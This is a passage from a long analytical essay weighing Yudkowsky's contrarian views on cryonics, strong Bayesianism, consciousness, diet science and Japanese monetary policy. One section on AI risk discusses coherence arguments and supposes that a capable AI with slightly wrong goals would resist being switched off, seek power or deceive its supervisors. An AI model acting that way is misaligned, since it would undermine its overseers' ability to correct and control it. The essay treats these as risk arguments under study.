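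Detailed criticism of cryonics now exists, but it comes mostly from people who want brain preservation to succeed. Hayworth set up his prize because he could not tell from cryonics companies' images whether a brain's wiring was intact. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* thanks Fahy's team warmly and then lists what they have failed to show. Supporters who demand proof that cryonics is impossible misplace the burden of proof, but these critics accept that they must produce the evidence themselves.

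### A bet that can be lost

Unlike many-worlds, cryonics costs its believers real money. A single revival would prove them right, whereas no realistic experiment can distinguish many-worlds from all its rivals. Showing that cryonics had failed would be harder, because a patient still frozen in 2200 might be revived in 2300. But researchers can test the second step now, and Nectome has already abandoned a plan because of the results.

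Advocates of cryonics also seldom claim to be sure of revival. Yudkowsky left it off his list of certainties, which Hallquist overlooked when making the charge against him. Any overconfidence concerns the decision to sign up. In 2010 Yudkowsky wrote that parents who do not sign up their children are lousy parents. That judgment makes sense only if signing up is so clearly a good bet that no decent person could decline it, but the break-even table shows that a reasonable person could easily decline.

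Some people may also have started to think about AI risk because they had signed up for cryonics. Sandberg pointed out that people in storage are exposed to every catastrophe before their revival, so anyone who expects to join them has a personal reason to want such risks reduced. An outsider who finds both beliefs in the same person should therefore not assume that the person reached them independently.

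## Strong Bayesianism

Yudkowsky thought a single method of reasoning led to all these beliefs, a more ambitious explanation for why one person might hold them than temperament or shared friends. If so, a fault in the method would count against his judgment on every one of them.

### From Bayes' rule to program length

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some evidence E has come in:

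P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the credence in H before the evidence. When someone compares two hypotheses, P(E) cancels out, and the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. People disagree about where the priors should come from, not about the algebra.

One answer is the formal version of Occam's razor, which halves a theory's prior for every extra bit in its description. It goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s treated each hypothesis as a computer program that prints the data. Suppose a machine has printed "01" five hundred times in a row. One program prints "01" forever. Another prints it five hundred times and then prints only 1s. Both fit the data, but the second has to contain the number 500 and an instruction to switch. If that takes 15 more bits, the second program starts out 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times less probable,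 so it is reasonable to expect the machine to print 0 next.

In this case, the next digit will show whether the preference was right. But if the two programs would print the same digits forever, all possible evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds stay at the value set by program length. Most scientists would say that there is no way to decide between the two, while a strong Bayesian would say that the odds are 32,768 to 1.

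Many people use Bayesian methods without being strong Bayesians. Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguishes the weak and strong positions in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020). A weak Bayesian thinks Bayesian mathematics is very often the right tool in statistics, while a strong Bayesian thinks any other method works only to the extent that it approximates a Bayesian one.

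### Science or Bayes

Yudkowsky's *The Dilemma: Science or Bayes?* (2008) begins with a comment from the reader who worried that he had accepted many-worlds too easily. In reply, Yudkowsky explained why he had written so much about physics. In health care or economics, he said, it may be impossible to state formally which hypothesis is simplest, but in physics one could write the rival theories as programs and count the lines.

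Physicists' own rules require a new theory to make a new prediction and pass the test, and many-worlds offers no prediction that anyone can test yet. In his view, physicists who wait for one are being good scientists but are still wrong, because the simplest equations contain no exception for large objects. He described the choice as "rejecting the scientific method, or embracing insanity".

The essay also contains a good argument against its own advice. Yudkowsky writes that science began as a rebellion against people who thought they could work out the universe by reasoning alone. The rule that only experiments count stops anyone from adding angels to a theory because angels seem elegant, and he doubted that lessons in Solomonoff's theory could replace this protection. Robert Aumann, who won a Nobel prize and proved that Bayesians with similar priors cannot agree to disagree, is also a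 religious believer who helped to test whether the Torah contains coded prophecies. Yudkowsky did not want even Aumann to think that he could forget about experiments, but the essay never explains why its readers could.

Yudkowsky applied the lesson to cryonics in *When Science Can't Help* (2008). At 18, he had believed that consciousness came from loops in time hidden in quantum gravity. The theory made a testable prediction about structures inside neurons, so he was meeting the usual scientific standards. Under those standards, he could have spent ten years on the test and then been congratulated for admitting his mistake. He wanted a method that would have let him see the mistake earlier.

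People often reject cryonics because nobody has revived a patient. Yudkowsky replied that missing evidence counts against a claim only if the evidence should have turned up by now. Suppose that if a snake oil cured cancer, doctors would have had a 95 per cent chance of noticing by now. The fact that they haven't noticed a cure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05, and lowers a 5 per cent credence in the oil to about 0.3 per cent. But if future technology could revive today's patients, the chance that someone would already have revived a frozen mammal might be only 2 per cent. The fact that nobody has done so then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98, and lowers a 5 per cent credence in cryonics only to 4.9 per cent.

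He added that people who call cryonics unscientific are misapplying science, and that the correct scientific verdict is "not proven". The essay ends with a joke about the limits of testing, in which a theory is refuted experimentally by the extinction of the species. AI risk fits the method because nobody can wait for that result before making up their mind.

These examples depend on two different ideas. The case for many-worlds needs program-length priors, because there is no evidence to compare. The argument about cryonics needs only the rule that failing a test nobody could have passed proves little, which weak Bayesians and most scientists accept. That argument removes one bad objection, but whether cryonics is likely to work still depends on what happens to brains. Strong Bayesianism therefore does less to unite the package than Yudkowsky suggested.

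It doesn't reliably lead to many-worlds either. The founders of QBism (short for "quantum Bayesianism"), Carlton Caves, Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack, treat probability as a degree of belief and extend that view even to the wavefunction, yet they reject many-worlds. They clearly understand Bayes, though they would also reject the claim that program length fixes the one correct prior.

Some early readers questioned the contrast between science and Bayes. A commenter under the cryonics essay, apparently Hanson, wrote that this mythic "Science" hardly exists as a social practice. A working scientist wrote that Bayesian probability had shaped his whole approach to research, and that a colleague who disliked mathematics reasoned the same way without knowing it. Another reader asked how much of the argument came from a real discovery about method and how much from a need to play down a scientific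 mainstream that did not support Yudkowsky's favourite beliefs.

### Why nobody can count the lines

Comparing theories by counting lines of code, as Yudkowsky claims one could, is harder than it sounds. To find the shortest program that prints some data, one has to rule out every shorter one. Some of these will run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which of them will eventually stop. So in general one can't prove that a program is the shortest. This makes Solomonoff's priors impossible to compute, even with an arbitrarily fast computer, so anyone who quotes odds based on them is estimating how simple a theory looks.

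The answer also depends on the programming language. An instruction that takes one line in one language may take fifty in another. A translator of fixed length partly solves this problem. It lets a program written in one language run in another, so changing languages never changes a length by more than a constant. But a difference of only 10 bits, little more than one typed character, changes the odds by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. In the earlier example, 20 bits gave many-worlds a million-to-one advantage over collapse. A language that favours collapse by 10 bits more would reduce that advantage to about a thousand to one, and one that favours it by 30 bits more would make collapse about a thousand times more probable than many-worlds.

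Supporters reply that a fixed constant stops mattering once enough data has come in. That is true if the hypotheses make different predictions, because the evidence keeps multiplying the odds. But evidence can't change the odds between hypotheses that make the same predictions, so the arbitrary choice of language continues to affect them however much data comes in. The method is therefore weakest on the questions where it was supposed to get ahead of science.

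Solomonoff induction is also hard to use for choosing between interpretations of a theory. Its programs print observations, so two interpretations that predict the same observations can share a program. A program that prints what a physicist will see in the laboratory doesn't have to specify whether other branches exist. One can prefer the interpretation that seems closest to the shortest program, but that preference is a philosophical addition to the mathematics.

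Real people also lack what philosophers call logical omniscience, the ability to see everything that follows from what they know. The standard rules of probability require it. For example, someone who hasn't looked up the quadrillionth digit of pi would sensibly give each of the ten possible digits a credence of 0.1. But the digit follows from the definition of pi, so the rules require a credence of 1 in the correct digit and 0 in the others. They don't allow for learning by thinking, which is awkward for a community that changes its mind mostly by reading long arguments.

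The last gap is that Bayes' rule doesn't explain where hypotheses come from. In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's laws predicted. They considered an undiscovered planet, a belt of dust and a small change to the law of gravity. They could have used Bayes' rule to divide their credence precisely among these options, but the right answer was general relativity, which nobody had thought of. Ngo makes the same point about modern physics in a later essay. One bit of evidence rules out half the possibilities, so if everyone with a doctorate in fundamental physics had contributed a single bit towards uniting quantum theory with gravity, they would have solved the problem many times over. They haven't, because most of the work is in building a theory worth testing.

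Solomonoff induction avoids the problem by including every possible program from the start. *Against strong bayesianism* compares this ideal reasoner to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every response in a gigantic table. Blockhead could give perfect answers without doing anything that resembles thinking. Likewise, a reasoner that simulates every logically possible universe isn't a better version of a human thinker, and people may have little to learn from it. In the essay's dialogue, Alice tries to imitate the ideal. She proposes to consider every sceptical hypothesis, calculate her credences to many decimal places and stop making predictions in advance, since an ideal Bayesian gains nothing from them. Each time, Bob tells her to use common sense instead.

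A commenter replied by comparing Bayesianism to the Carnot engine, a theoretical heat engine with the maximum possible efficiency. Nobody can build one, and its equations alone won't improve a car's mileage, but engineers still use it to learn where real engines lose energy. This is a fair defence of Bayesianism as a source of advice, but it doesn't justify odds of a million to one, which someone would have to calculate.

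### Hallquist's charge and Alexander's reply

Hallquist made a simpler complaint in *LessWrong against scientific rationality* (2015). He wrote that, looking back over the Sequences, it was clear that "attacking mainstream scientific rationality was always the entire point". Alexander replied within a week. His general objection was that Hallquist had blamed a whole community for one man's mistakes. Their disagreements about philosophy and diet concern particular fields, but the rest of the exchange bears on whether Yudkowsky's method is sound.

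Hallquist said Yudkowsky should have told readers to study interpretations other than many-worlds, though he did not object to Yudkowsky's belief in many-worlds itself. *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* shows that Yudkowsky had done so. The first post of his physics series warned that many scientists rejected its approach, and in a comment he told readers to check a textbook or ask a physicist they trusted. However, the same warning said that his realist view was probably the majority view among theoretical physicists, a claim that *Nature*'s later survey does little to support.

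On cryonics, Alexander found a comment in which Yudkowsky gave the core technology an 80 to 90 per cent chance of working but refused to estimate the chance that humanity would last long enough to use it. Alexander guessed a 75 per cent chance that the cryonics companies would survive and a 10 per cent chance that humanity would. Multiplying these by 90 per cent gives a little under 7 per cent, which does not support the charge that Yudkowsky was certain cryonics would work. But Alexander thought Yudkowsky's figure for the technology was too high, and the neuroscientists later surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues were also much less hopeful.

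Hallquist's strongest argument about the method was that people need the rules of science, even if an ideal reasoner perhaps wouldn't. Science relies on institutions to catch individual mistakes, and an amateur who wants to overrule experts needs to show that he has something better.

Alexander answered that Yudkowsky wanted to make science stricter, and pointed out that one of the essays Hallquist attacked was called "Science Isn't Strict Enough". He gave the example of parapsychology, where a well-conducted meta-analysis of many experiments had found evidence for psychic powers with p < 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Results this strong would almost never occur by chance if there were no such powers. Scientists still don't believe in them, and Alexander said they are right because the prior probability is so low. In his view, everyone already chooses Bayes over the formal rules when the result is absurd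 enough.

The arithmetic supports him. The tiny p-value rules out luck but not faulty experiments. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a field's methods would produce such a result even if psychic powers don't exist, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 100. A credence of one in a billion then rises to at most one in ten million.

Still, the example doesn't justify what Yudkowsky did with many-worlds. The low prior for psychic powers comes from centuries of successful physics and biology, and nearly all scientists share it, whereas the prior for many-worlds comes from a judgment about simplicity that physicists and philosophers dispute. One can accept Alexander's case for using priors and still think an amateur's prior is a poor reason to call the experts mistaken.

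Alexander also had a practical argument. When he was training as a psychiatrist, two senior colleagues at different hospitals gave him opposite answers to the same questions, and each assured him that the research would obviously support their own answer. Patients couldn't wait fifty years for the matter to be settled, so he needed to learn how to think about uncertain evidence. He compared clear thinking to rocket science and called the Sequences "a cry for textbooks", since good evidence-based ones did not exist.

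This is a better defense of the project than of its results. If nobody yet has a tested way to teach clear thinking, the rationalists' training is no reason to trust them over specialists. Hallquist is wrong that LessWrong was hostile to science, but right that it had not shown it could do better. Alexander conceded the main point about temperament, saying that he found Yudkowsky overconfident "a lot of the time" and had told him so. He also accepted that a community willing to go beyond what science has proved will sometimes go too far, because reducing one kind of error increases the other.

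### How the community revised the theory

The most serious technical work on these gaps came from people close to Yudkowsky. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Logical Induction* calls the assumption of logical omniscience a hole in our basic understanding of reasoning. In 2016, researchers at MIRI proposed a way to fill it. Their paper, *Logical induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, later version 2020), describes a program that runs an imaginary market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays one dollar if somebody proves the statement, so the share's price acts as a credence.

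The traders in this market are simple computer programs. The prices must prevent any trader with limited losses from making unlimited profits. If the market consistently priced "this digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents for digits too hard to compute, a trader could get rich by selling those shares, so the price settles near 10 cents. Once someone computes the digit, the price goes to $0 or $1. The credences come to obey the laws of probability in the long run, but may violate them at any given moment. The program is also far too slow for practical use.

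*Radical Probabilism* (2020) presented LessWrong's readers with a different revision, by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Bayes' rule assumes that one becomes certain of the evidence, but someone who sees a piece of cloth by candlelight may only become more confident that it is green. Jeffrey allowed experience to shift credences without making anything certain, and the usual rule is the special case in which the evidence does become certain.

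Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in the same year, deals with incomplete hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything that might happen, but an infra-Bayesian one can leave part of the world unspecified by allowing a range of probabilities. The agent then judges each action by its worst expected result within that range. Suppose all you know about an urn is that between 20 and 60 per cent of its balls are red. A bet that pays $10 for a red ball is worth $2, its expected value if only 20 per cent are red. Kosoy and Appel designed the theory for agents that, like all real ones, live in a world too large and complicated for them to model completely.

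Ngo (2024) wants a larger change. He argues in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* that the basic mistake is to treat statements as either true or false. "The Earth is a sphere" is strictly false, since mountains exist, so a careful Bayesian should give it a credence near 0. Yet it is an excellent model for astronomy and far closer to the truth than a flat Earth. He thinks we should ask how accurate a model is and what it is good for. Bayes' rule would then be a special case for simple situations where we have already listed all the hypotheses and exactly one is true. He admits that nobody has a satisfactory definition of degrees of truth.

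LessWrong's editors promoted the essay, and readers gave it 218 points. The most popular reply, with 153 points, came from John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, who defended Bayesianism. He thought "large" and "quiet" have several meanings, and that a Bayesian can handle this by being uncertain about which one a speaker intended. He agreed that Bayesianism says almost nothing about how people build models, but denied that it hinders them. Ngo has since changed his mind about part of this and now regards logical induction as a major step towards a formal theory of science. The community rewarded an attack on its founder's philosophy, so it isn't treating that philosophy as a creed. The revisions also give less support to the old confidence about questions that no experiment can decide.

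### Whether AI risk depends on it

The case for AI risk could rely on strong Bayesianism in how forecasters reason or in how they expect machines to reason. Forecasters don't need it to take the risk seriously. Engineers calculate whether a bridge will hold before anyone drives over it, without deriving prior probabilities from the lengths of computer programs. If a technology might kill everyone, the lack of proof is a good reason to investigate it.

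High confidence is harder to justify. *Why I'm not a Bayesian* warns that nobody should be very confident about subjects, such as superintelligence, for which nobody has a sophisticated model. Suppose a forecaster divides the future of AI into three scenarios and puts 90 per cent on the one in which people lose control and die. If there is a 50 per cent chance that events will fit none of the three, the probability of that scenario falls to 45 per cent. The total risk then also depends on possibilities that nobody has described. This objection applies equally to a forecaster who is 99 per cent sure that AI is safe.

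Uncertainty of this kind can also affect what people should do. In *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues against precise credences, using the example of work towards a pause in AI development. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, but it might come too early, while the most advanced systems still differ too much from the dangerous ones. He suggests one might refuse to say which result is more likely in such a case, though he isn't confident that this example calls for it.

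Yudkowsky and others have argued that a sufficiently capable agent, including a machine, will act as if it were maximising expected utility. That means giving each outcome a value, weighting it by its probability and choosing the action with the highest total. They argue that agents that fail to do this can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent for each swap. Someone can trade it from A to C to B and back to A, and it then has what it started with, less three cents. Inconsistent beliefs can be exploited in a similar way. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Only one ticket will pay out, so the agent spends $1.20 and gets back $1.

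In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions, one can describe all its choices as maximising expected utility. Supporters of the argument add that capable systems will tend to stop making exploitable mistakes, because training or self-improvement will remove them. For almost any goal, an agent can achieve more if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so, they argue, a powerful maximiser with slightly wrong goals would resist human control.

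These coherence arguments give little support to strong Bayesianism. They require an agent's credences to be consistent with one another, but don't specify what its initial credences should be. An agent that begins almost certain the moon is made of cheese can still avoid every combination of bets that guarantees a loss.

They are also weaker evidence about AI than they first appear. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour can count as maximising some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser of a function that assigns 1 to the exact history in which it twitches as it does and 0 to every other history. So the theorem alone doesn't imply that a machine will seek resources or resist being switched off. That would require its utility function to be about the state of the world, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

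In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed an earlier step, the theorem's assumption that an agent can rank any two options. Imagine an agent that prefers a holiday in Rome to the same holiday with worse weather, but has no preference between either holiday and a new piano. It might swap the better holiday for the piano, then the piano for the holiday with worse weather, and end up worse off. But it can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. An agent that follows this rule still isn't an expected utility maximiser.

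Defenders reply that training may remove an agent's incomplete preferences as it makes the agent more effective, or that the agent may change itself to remove them. Both are possible, but they are predictions about engineering and need evidence from real systems. People are also incoherent by these standards, yet they have seized power and driven other species to extinction.

That last observation leads to a case for AI risk that doesn't depend on any theorem. Developers build systems that make plans and pursue goals because they are useful. They cannot specify exactly what they want, so training may reward behaviour that only looks good or produce goals that go wrong in new situations. A system that plans well may then identify acquiring power or deceiving its supervisors as a way to achieve its goals. In 2022 Ngo, who had rejected strong Bayesianism two years earlier, made a similar argument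 with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann in a paper on how modern neural networks learn.

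## Philosophical zombies, diet science and Japanese monetary policy

Many-worlds and strong Bayesianism are poor tests of Yudkowsky's judgment, because no foreseeable event will show whether he was right about them. He has also rejected specialists' views on consciousness, diet and central banking. Philosophers still disagree about consciousness, but nutrition researchers have since run careful trials, and the Bank of Japan has tried something close to the policy he favoured.

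### Zombies

Philosophical zombies are physically identical to people and behave just as we do, but they have no consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some of them spend a lot of time discussing consciousness. Hardly anyone thinks zombies exist, but if they are even possible, physicalism (the view that everything is physical) seems to be false.

The 2008 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the most systematic use of the idea, in a 1996 book. He claims that we can conceive, without contradiction, of a world that matches ours atom for atom but contains no experience, and argues that such a world is therefore possible. If it is, the physical facts don't guarantee that anyone is conscious, so consciousness must be something over and above them. Tables are different, because the positions of all the atoms in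 a room determine whether there is a table in it.

Yudkowsky answered in a long essay in 2008. When a philosopher types the word "zombie", activity in the brain causes the keystrokes through nerves and muscles. The philosopher's zombie twin types the same word from the same physical causes. So if zombies are possible, Yudkowsky argued, consciousness doesn't cause philosophers to write about consciousness, and it is an astonishing coincidence that what they write about it is true. Chalmers had already seen this problem and accepted it, describing his own zombie twin writing chapter after chapter about experiences it didn't have. Yudkowsky suggested that no one had ever accepted a less plausible implication of their own view.

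Epiphenomenalism is the view that physical events cause experiences but experiences cause nothing. Yudkowsky told his readers that epiphenomenalism was the standard term for the view of people who infer from the possibility of zombies that consciousness is not physical, and said he was not attacking a straw man. Chalmers then commented under the essay that he thought zombies were possible but did not endorse epiphenomenalism. Someone who thinks zombies are possible can instead be an interactionist, who holds that consciousness is non-physical and moves atoms, or can hold that consciousness belongs to the inner nature of matter, which physics does not describe.

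Bentham's Bulldog, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Omnizoid, made this the first charge in his 2023 attack on Yudkowsky. He imagines an undetectable spirit called Casper, who occasionally makes a planet vanish by wishing it away. Casper has effects, but we can also imagine a world without him in which some other law makes the same planets vanish at the same moments. Likewise, consciousness might move atoms in our world, while in the zombie world a different law moves them in exactly the same way. If so, an argument against epiphenomenalism does not refute Chalmers, who can choose one of the other views.

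Yudkowsky replied to Chalmers that if consciousness is one of the causes of a neuron's firing, then a world containing all those causes contains consciousness, so it isn't a zombie world. In 2023 he added that his critic had misrepresented him. He said he had meant that philosophers are confused about what the thought experiment shows, not that they openly claim to prove epiphenomenalism from zombies. That position is defensible, but it isn't what he told his readers in 2008, and anyone who trusted his summary would have misunderstood what Chalmers believed.

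A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness agreed that Yudkowsky had made the mistake but denied that it was elementary. The commenter wrote that the error is subtle and that many philosophers of mind think one can get from zombies to epiphenomenalism with some plausible further assumptions. (An obvious candidate is that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.) Yudkowsky had probably met that view in his reading. The commenter had seen far worse confusion when marking students' work, and Bentham's Bulldog admitted that he had exaggerated. But the commenter also thought Yudkowsky was much too confident on every subject in the post.

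Yudkowsky also argued, without relying on epiphenomenalism, that zombies might be impossible because of a contradiction nobody has noticed. Someone who has checked only 3, 5 and 7 can easily conceive that all odd numbers are prime, but 9 is not. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if zombies were impossible, somebody should be able to say where the contradiction lies, and so far nobody has.

About half of professional philosophers agree with Yudkowsky that zombies are impossible. In a 2009 survey by Chalmers and David Bourget, 16 per cent called them inconceivable, 36 per cent conceivable but impossible, and 23 per cent possible. A 2020 survey had similar results. On this question, Yudkowsky is contrarian only in how confident he is. He made it one of his three anchor beliefs and complained that philosophy was "too slow" if it still considered the debate open. Alexander replied in *Contra Hallquist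 On Scientific Rationality* that philosophy is hard in a way that makes it seem easy to each person doing it. His example was Hallquist, who claimed to have seen through a famous argument for the existence of God when he was about twelve.

Bentham's Bulldog had two further complaints. The first was about functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares. It holds that people should choose as if they were settling the result everywhere their way of deciding is run or simulated. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that in one far-fetched case, under the theory an agent should burn to death to save $100, because an agent with that policy would almost certainly never have faced the fire. Most decision theorists would reject that advice. But the commenter pointed out that a leading philosophy journal had published a defence of the theory, co-written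 by Soares, so it is not the work of a crank. The second complaint was about Yudkowsky's near certainty that pigs are not conscious. Scientists who write on the subject widely agree that all mammals are conscious, though a few serious philosophers have doubted it.

### Diet

In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009), Yudkowsky wrote, without hedging, that dietary scientists had "killed millions" by ignoring their own experimental evidence, and had condemned hundreds of millions more to obesity with high-fructose corn syrup. His source was Gary Taubes, a science journalist who had spent years attacking the official advice to eat less fat. Yudkowsky listed Taubes among a few contrarians whose complaint against a field made him take notice.

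Most nutrition scientists thought people got fat because they took in more energy than they used. Taubes didn't deny that they did, but he thought the overeating was a result of getting fat. In his account, sugar and refined starch raise the level of insulin, a hormone that makes fat cells store fuel. Less fuel is then left for the rest of the body, so the person feels hungry and moves less.

Alexander illustrates the idea with Clozaril, a psychiatric drug that makes the average patient gain about fifteen pounds. If somebody secretly added it to orange soda, Americans would get fat by eating more, but telling them to count calories would be much less useful than telling them to stop drinking the soda. Taubes thought refined carbohydrates acted like the drug. He liked to cite an experiment in which thin prisoners in Vermont tried to gain weight. Many failed, and those who succeeded lost the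 weight almost as soon as the experiment ended.

The insulin theory predicts that if people replace most of their carbohydrate with fat, but eat the same amount of protein and the same number of calories, their insulin will drop and they should lose body fat faster.

Kevin Hall, a physiologist at the US National Institutes of Health, and his colleagues published such a test in 2016. They kept 17 overweight or obese men in hospital wards for eight weeks and controlled everything they ate. Carbohydrate supplied half of the men's calories for the first four weeks, but only 5 per cent for the next four, when fat supplied 80 per cent. Insulin secretion fell by nearly half, as Taubes would have expected. But the men did not lose fat any faster, and at first they lost it more slowly. The energy they burned, measured in a sealed chamber, rose by only 57 kilocalories a day, about the amount in half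 a banana. A second method gave a rise of about 150. An organisation that Taubes had co-founded helped to pay for the study, so bias against him is unlikely to explain the result.

The trial was small, and all the men ate the two diets in the same order. Christopher Gardner of Stanford and his colleagues published a much larger one in 2018. They randomly assigned 609 overweight adults to a healthy low-fat diet or a healthy low-carbohydrate diet and taught them how to follow it, but let them choose and cook their own food. After a year, the low-fat group was getting 48 per cent of its calories from carbohydrate and the other group 30 per cent. The low-fat group had lost 5.3 kilograms on average and the low-carbohydrate group 6.0, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who secreted more insulin did no better on the low-carbohydrate diet than on the low-fat one, although the theory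 suggests that they should have.

Gardner's trial is a weaker test of Taubes's theory than it looks, because his team told both groups to avoid sugar and refined grains. If those foods cause weight gain, both groups should have lost weight, since both ate little of them. The trial does show that cutting carbohydrate in general has no great advantage over cutting fat.

David Ludwig, a Harvard professor who defends the insulin theory, objected that four weeks were too few for Hall's subjects to adapt. In 2018 he and his colleagues reported a trial of 164 adults who had already lost weight. Those on a low-carbohydrate diet burned about 200 kilocalories a day more than those on a high-carbohydrate diet. Hall disputed their calculation, and the argument continues. But the effect they are arguing over is modest, whereas Taubes had presented carbohydrate as the main cause of an epidemic.

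Alexander had reached much the same verdict before either trial appeared. He judged that half of Taubes's claims were wrong, a quarter were right but already well known, and a quarter were right and poorly known. He would presumably put some of the attack on low-fat advice in the last group. American guidelines had told people since 1980 to limit their total fat. In 2015, the government's expert advisers dropped that limit and put more emphasis on cutting refined grains and added sugar. Two prominent nutrition scientists wrote that the old policy had taken no account of the harm done by processed carbohydrate. An outsider who had listened to Taubes in 2009 would have been ahead of the guidelines on that subject.

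Yudkowsky's own accusation went further. Alexander defends the figure of millions of deaths by supposing that bad guidelines made obesity 10 per cent worse. At 370,000 obesity deaths a year, that comes to 37,000 a year, or 1.1 million over thirty years. But Alexander is guessing at the 10 per cent, and he assumes that people ate what the guidelines recommended. The remark about corn syrup is even harder to defend, because Americans' consumption of it peaked around 1999 and has since fallen by more than a third, while the share of adults who are obese rose from about 30 per cent to over 40.

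A later experiment by Hall's group supports the general idea that something in modern food upsets people's appetite. In 2019 the group reported that 20 volunteers had spent two weeks on highly processed food and two weeks on unprocessed food, eating as much as they wanted. The meals offered on the two diets contained the same amounts of sugar, fat and fibre, but the volunteers ate about 500 kilocalories a day more on the processed diet. So Taubes may have been right that the food drives the overeating but wrong about which ingredient is responsible.

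To his credit, Yudkowsky did not cling to the theory in his own life. Alexander reports that Yudkowsky used to ask him whether various ideas about diet were correct, and accepted it when the answer was no. On a dating profile, Yudkowsky described himself as "flitting from diet to diet, searching empirically for something that works".

### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's best-known success is in *Inadequate Equilibria*, his 2017 book about when to trust one's own judgment over experts'. Aaronson summarises its theory in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. An outsider is unlikely to beat a crowd of people competing for the same prize, such as traders looking for a mispriced share. But an institution can keep making an obvious mistake if nobody inside it would gain from correcting it, even when many of its experts know better.

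The Bank of Japan was Yudkowsky's main example. For most of the period from the late 1990s to 2012, prices in Japan fell slightly and the economy grew slowly. Yudkowsky thought the bank was plainly creating too little money, and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars. Even a small annual shortfall could add up to that much. Japan produces around $5 trillion of goods and services a year, so a shortfall of 2 per cent comes to $100 billion a year, or $2 trillion over two decades.

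Yudkowsky had no training in economics and relied heavily on the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks central banks should keep total spending in the economy growing at a steady rate. Three of the world's most eminent economists had also criticised the Bank of Japan for doing too little. In 1997 Milton Friedman urged it to create more money, in 1998 Paul Krugman wanted it to promise higher inflation, and Ben Bernanke, later head of the US central bank, accused it of paralysing itself. Yudkowsky's view was therefore contrarian only within the Bank of Japan, and he had taken a side in an existing dispute between experts. He recommends doing this in the book, where he argues that picking the right expert takes far less work than outdoing all of them.

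In April 2013 a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, promised to double the amount of money the bank had created within two years, and to raise inflation to 2 per cent in about the same time. Unemployment fell from 4.3 per cent in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in 2018. Total spending, which had been lower in 2012 than in 1997, grew by about a tenth in five years. But inflation soon fell back towards zero, and it did not stay above 2 per cent until 2022, when a weak yen and a worldwide rise in energy prices pushed it up.

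Economists disagree about how much of the recovery to credit to the bank. Unemployment also fell in America over the same years, so part of Japan's improvement might have happened anyway. Japan's working-age population was shrinking by about 1 per cent a year, and output per working-age person had been growing about as fast as America's even before 2013, so there was less lost growth to blame on tight money. The bank's former leaders had argued that creating more money achieves little once interest rates are at zero, and the missed target seems to support them. Sumner's side replies that the bank was still too cautious. That may be true, but it is hard to see what result would have counted against the theory if success is taken as evidence that easier money works and failure as evidence that the bank needed to do more.

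On the evidence so far, Yudkowsky was probably right that policy was too tight, though he may have overestimated the cost. The case is weaker evidence of foresight, because he published the book four years after the bank changed course and could choose the example knowing how things had turned out. Aaronson, who otherwise loved the book, complained that in about two thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies, the obstacle was a single person who could have solved the problem and chose not to. That explanation fits the Bank of Japan about as well as Yudkowsky's does, since the change came within weeks of a new governor's arrival, though voters had first elected a prime minister who wanted it.

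Yudkowsky's longest example in the book was about babies who cannot digest food and must be fed through a vein. The standard American formula contained soybean oil, which can damage their livers. He blamed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), among others, for not approving one with a better mix of fats. This claim was about the present, so it could be checked. In July 2018 the FDA approved a fish-oil formula for children who already had this liver disease. According to the label, nobody has shown that the product prevents the disease or that its mix of fats explains the good results. Here too, Yudkowsky sided with specialists, since doctors at Boston Children's Hospital had used the formula under special permission for years.

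### Falkenstein

Yudkowsky's short list of contrarians also included the economist Eric Falkenstein. According to standard finance theory, riskier shares earn higher returns on average. Falkenstein argued that the data show no such reward, and later studies have often found the same, though economists disagree about why.

In 2016 Falkenstein announced on his blog that he was about to be baptised. *An Economist's Rational Road to Christianity* (Falkenstein, 2016) presents his conversion as an inference from biology. He accepts that wolves became sheepdogs and that bacteria develop resistance to penicillin, but denies that such changes can add up to new species. "There is no way a natural process created humans," he writes. He concludes that something designed us, and he identifies the designer as the Christian God because of the good sense he finds in the New Testament.

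When LessWrong readers questioned him, Falkenstein said that the difficulty of evolving a new function doubles with every extra mutation it needs. This would be true if all the mutations had to occur together. Getting ten heads from ten coins takes about a thousand attempts if you have to toss them all again after every failure, but only about five if you can keep the heads and toss just the tails again. Natural selection can preserve a useful mutation until the next one occurs, and biologists have found many organs and proteins whose intermediate stages were useful. Falkenstein said he would change his mind if somebody watched a complex new function evolve in the laboratory.

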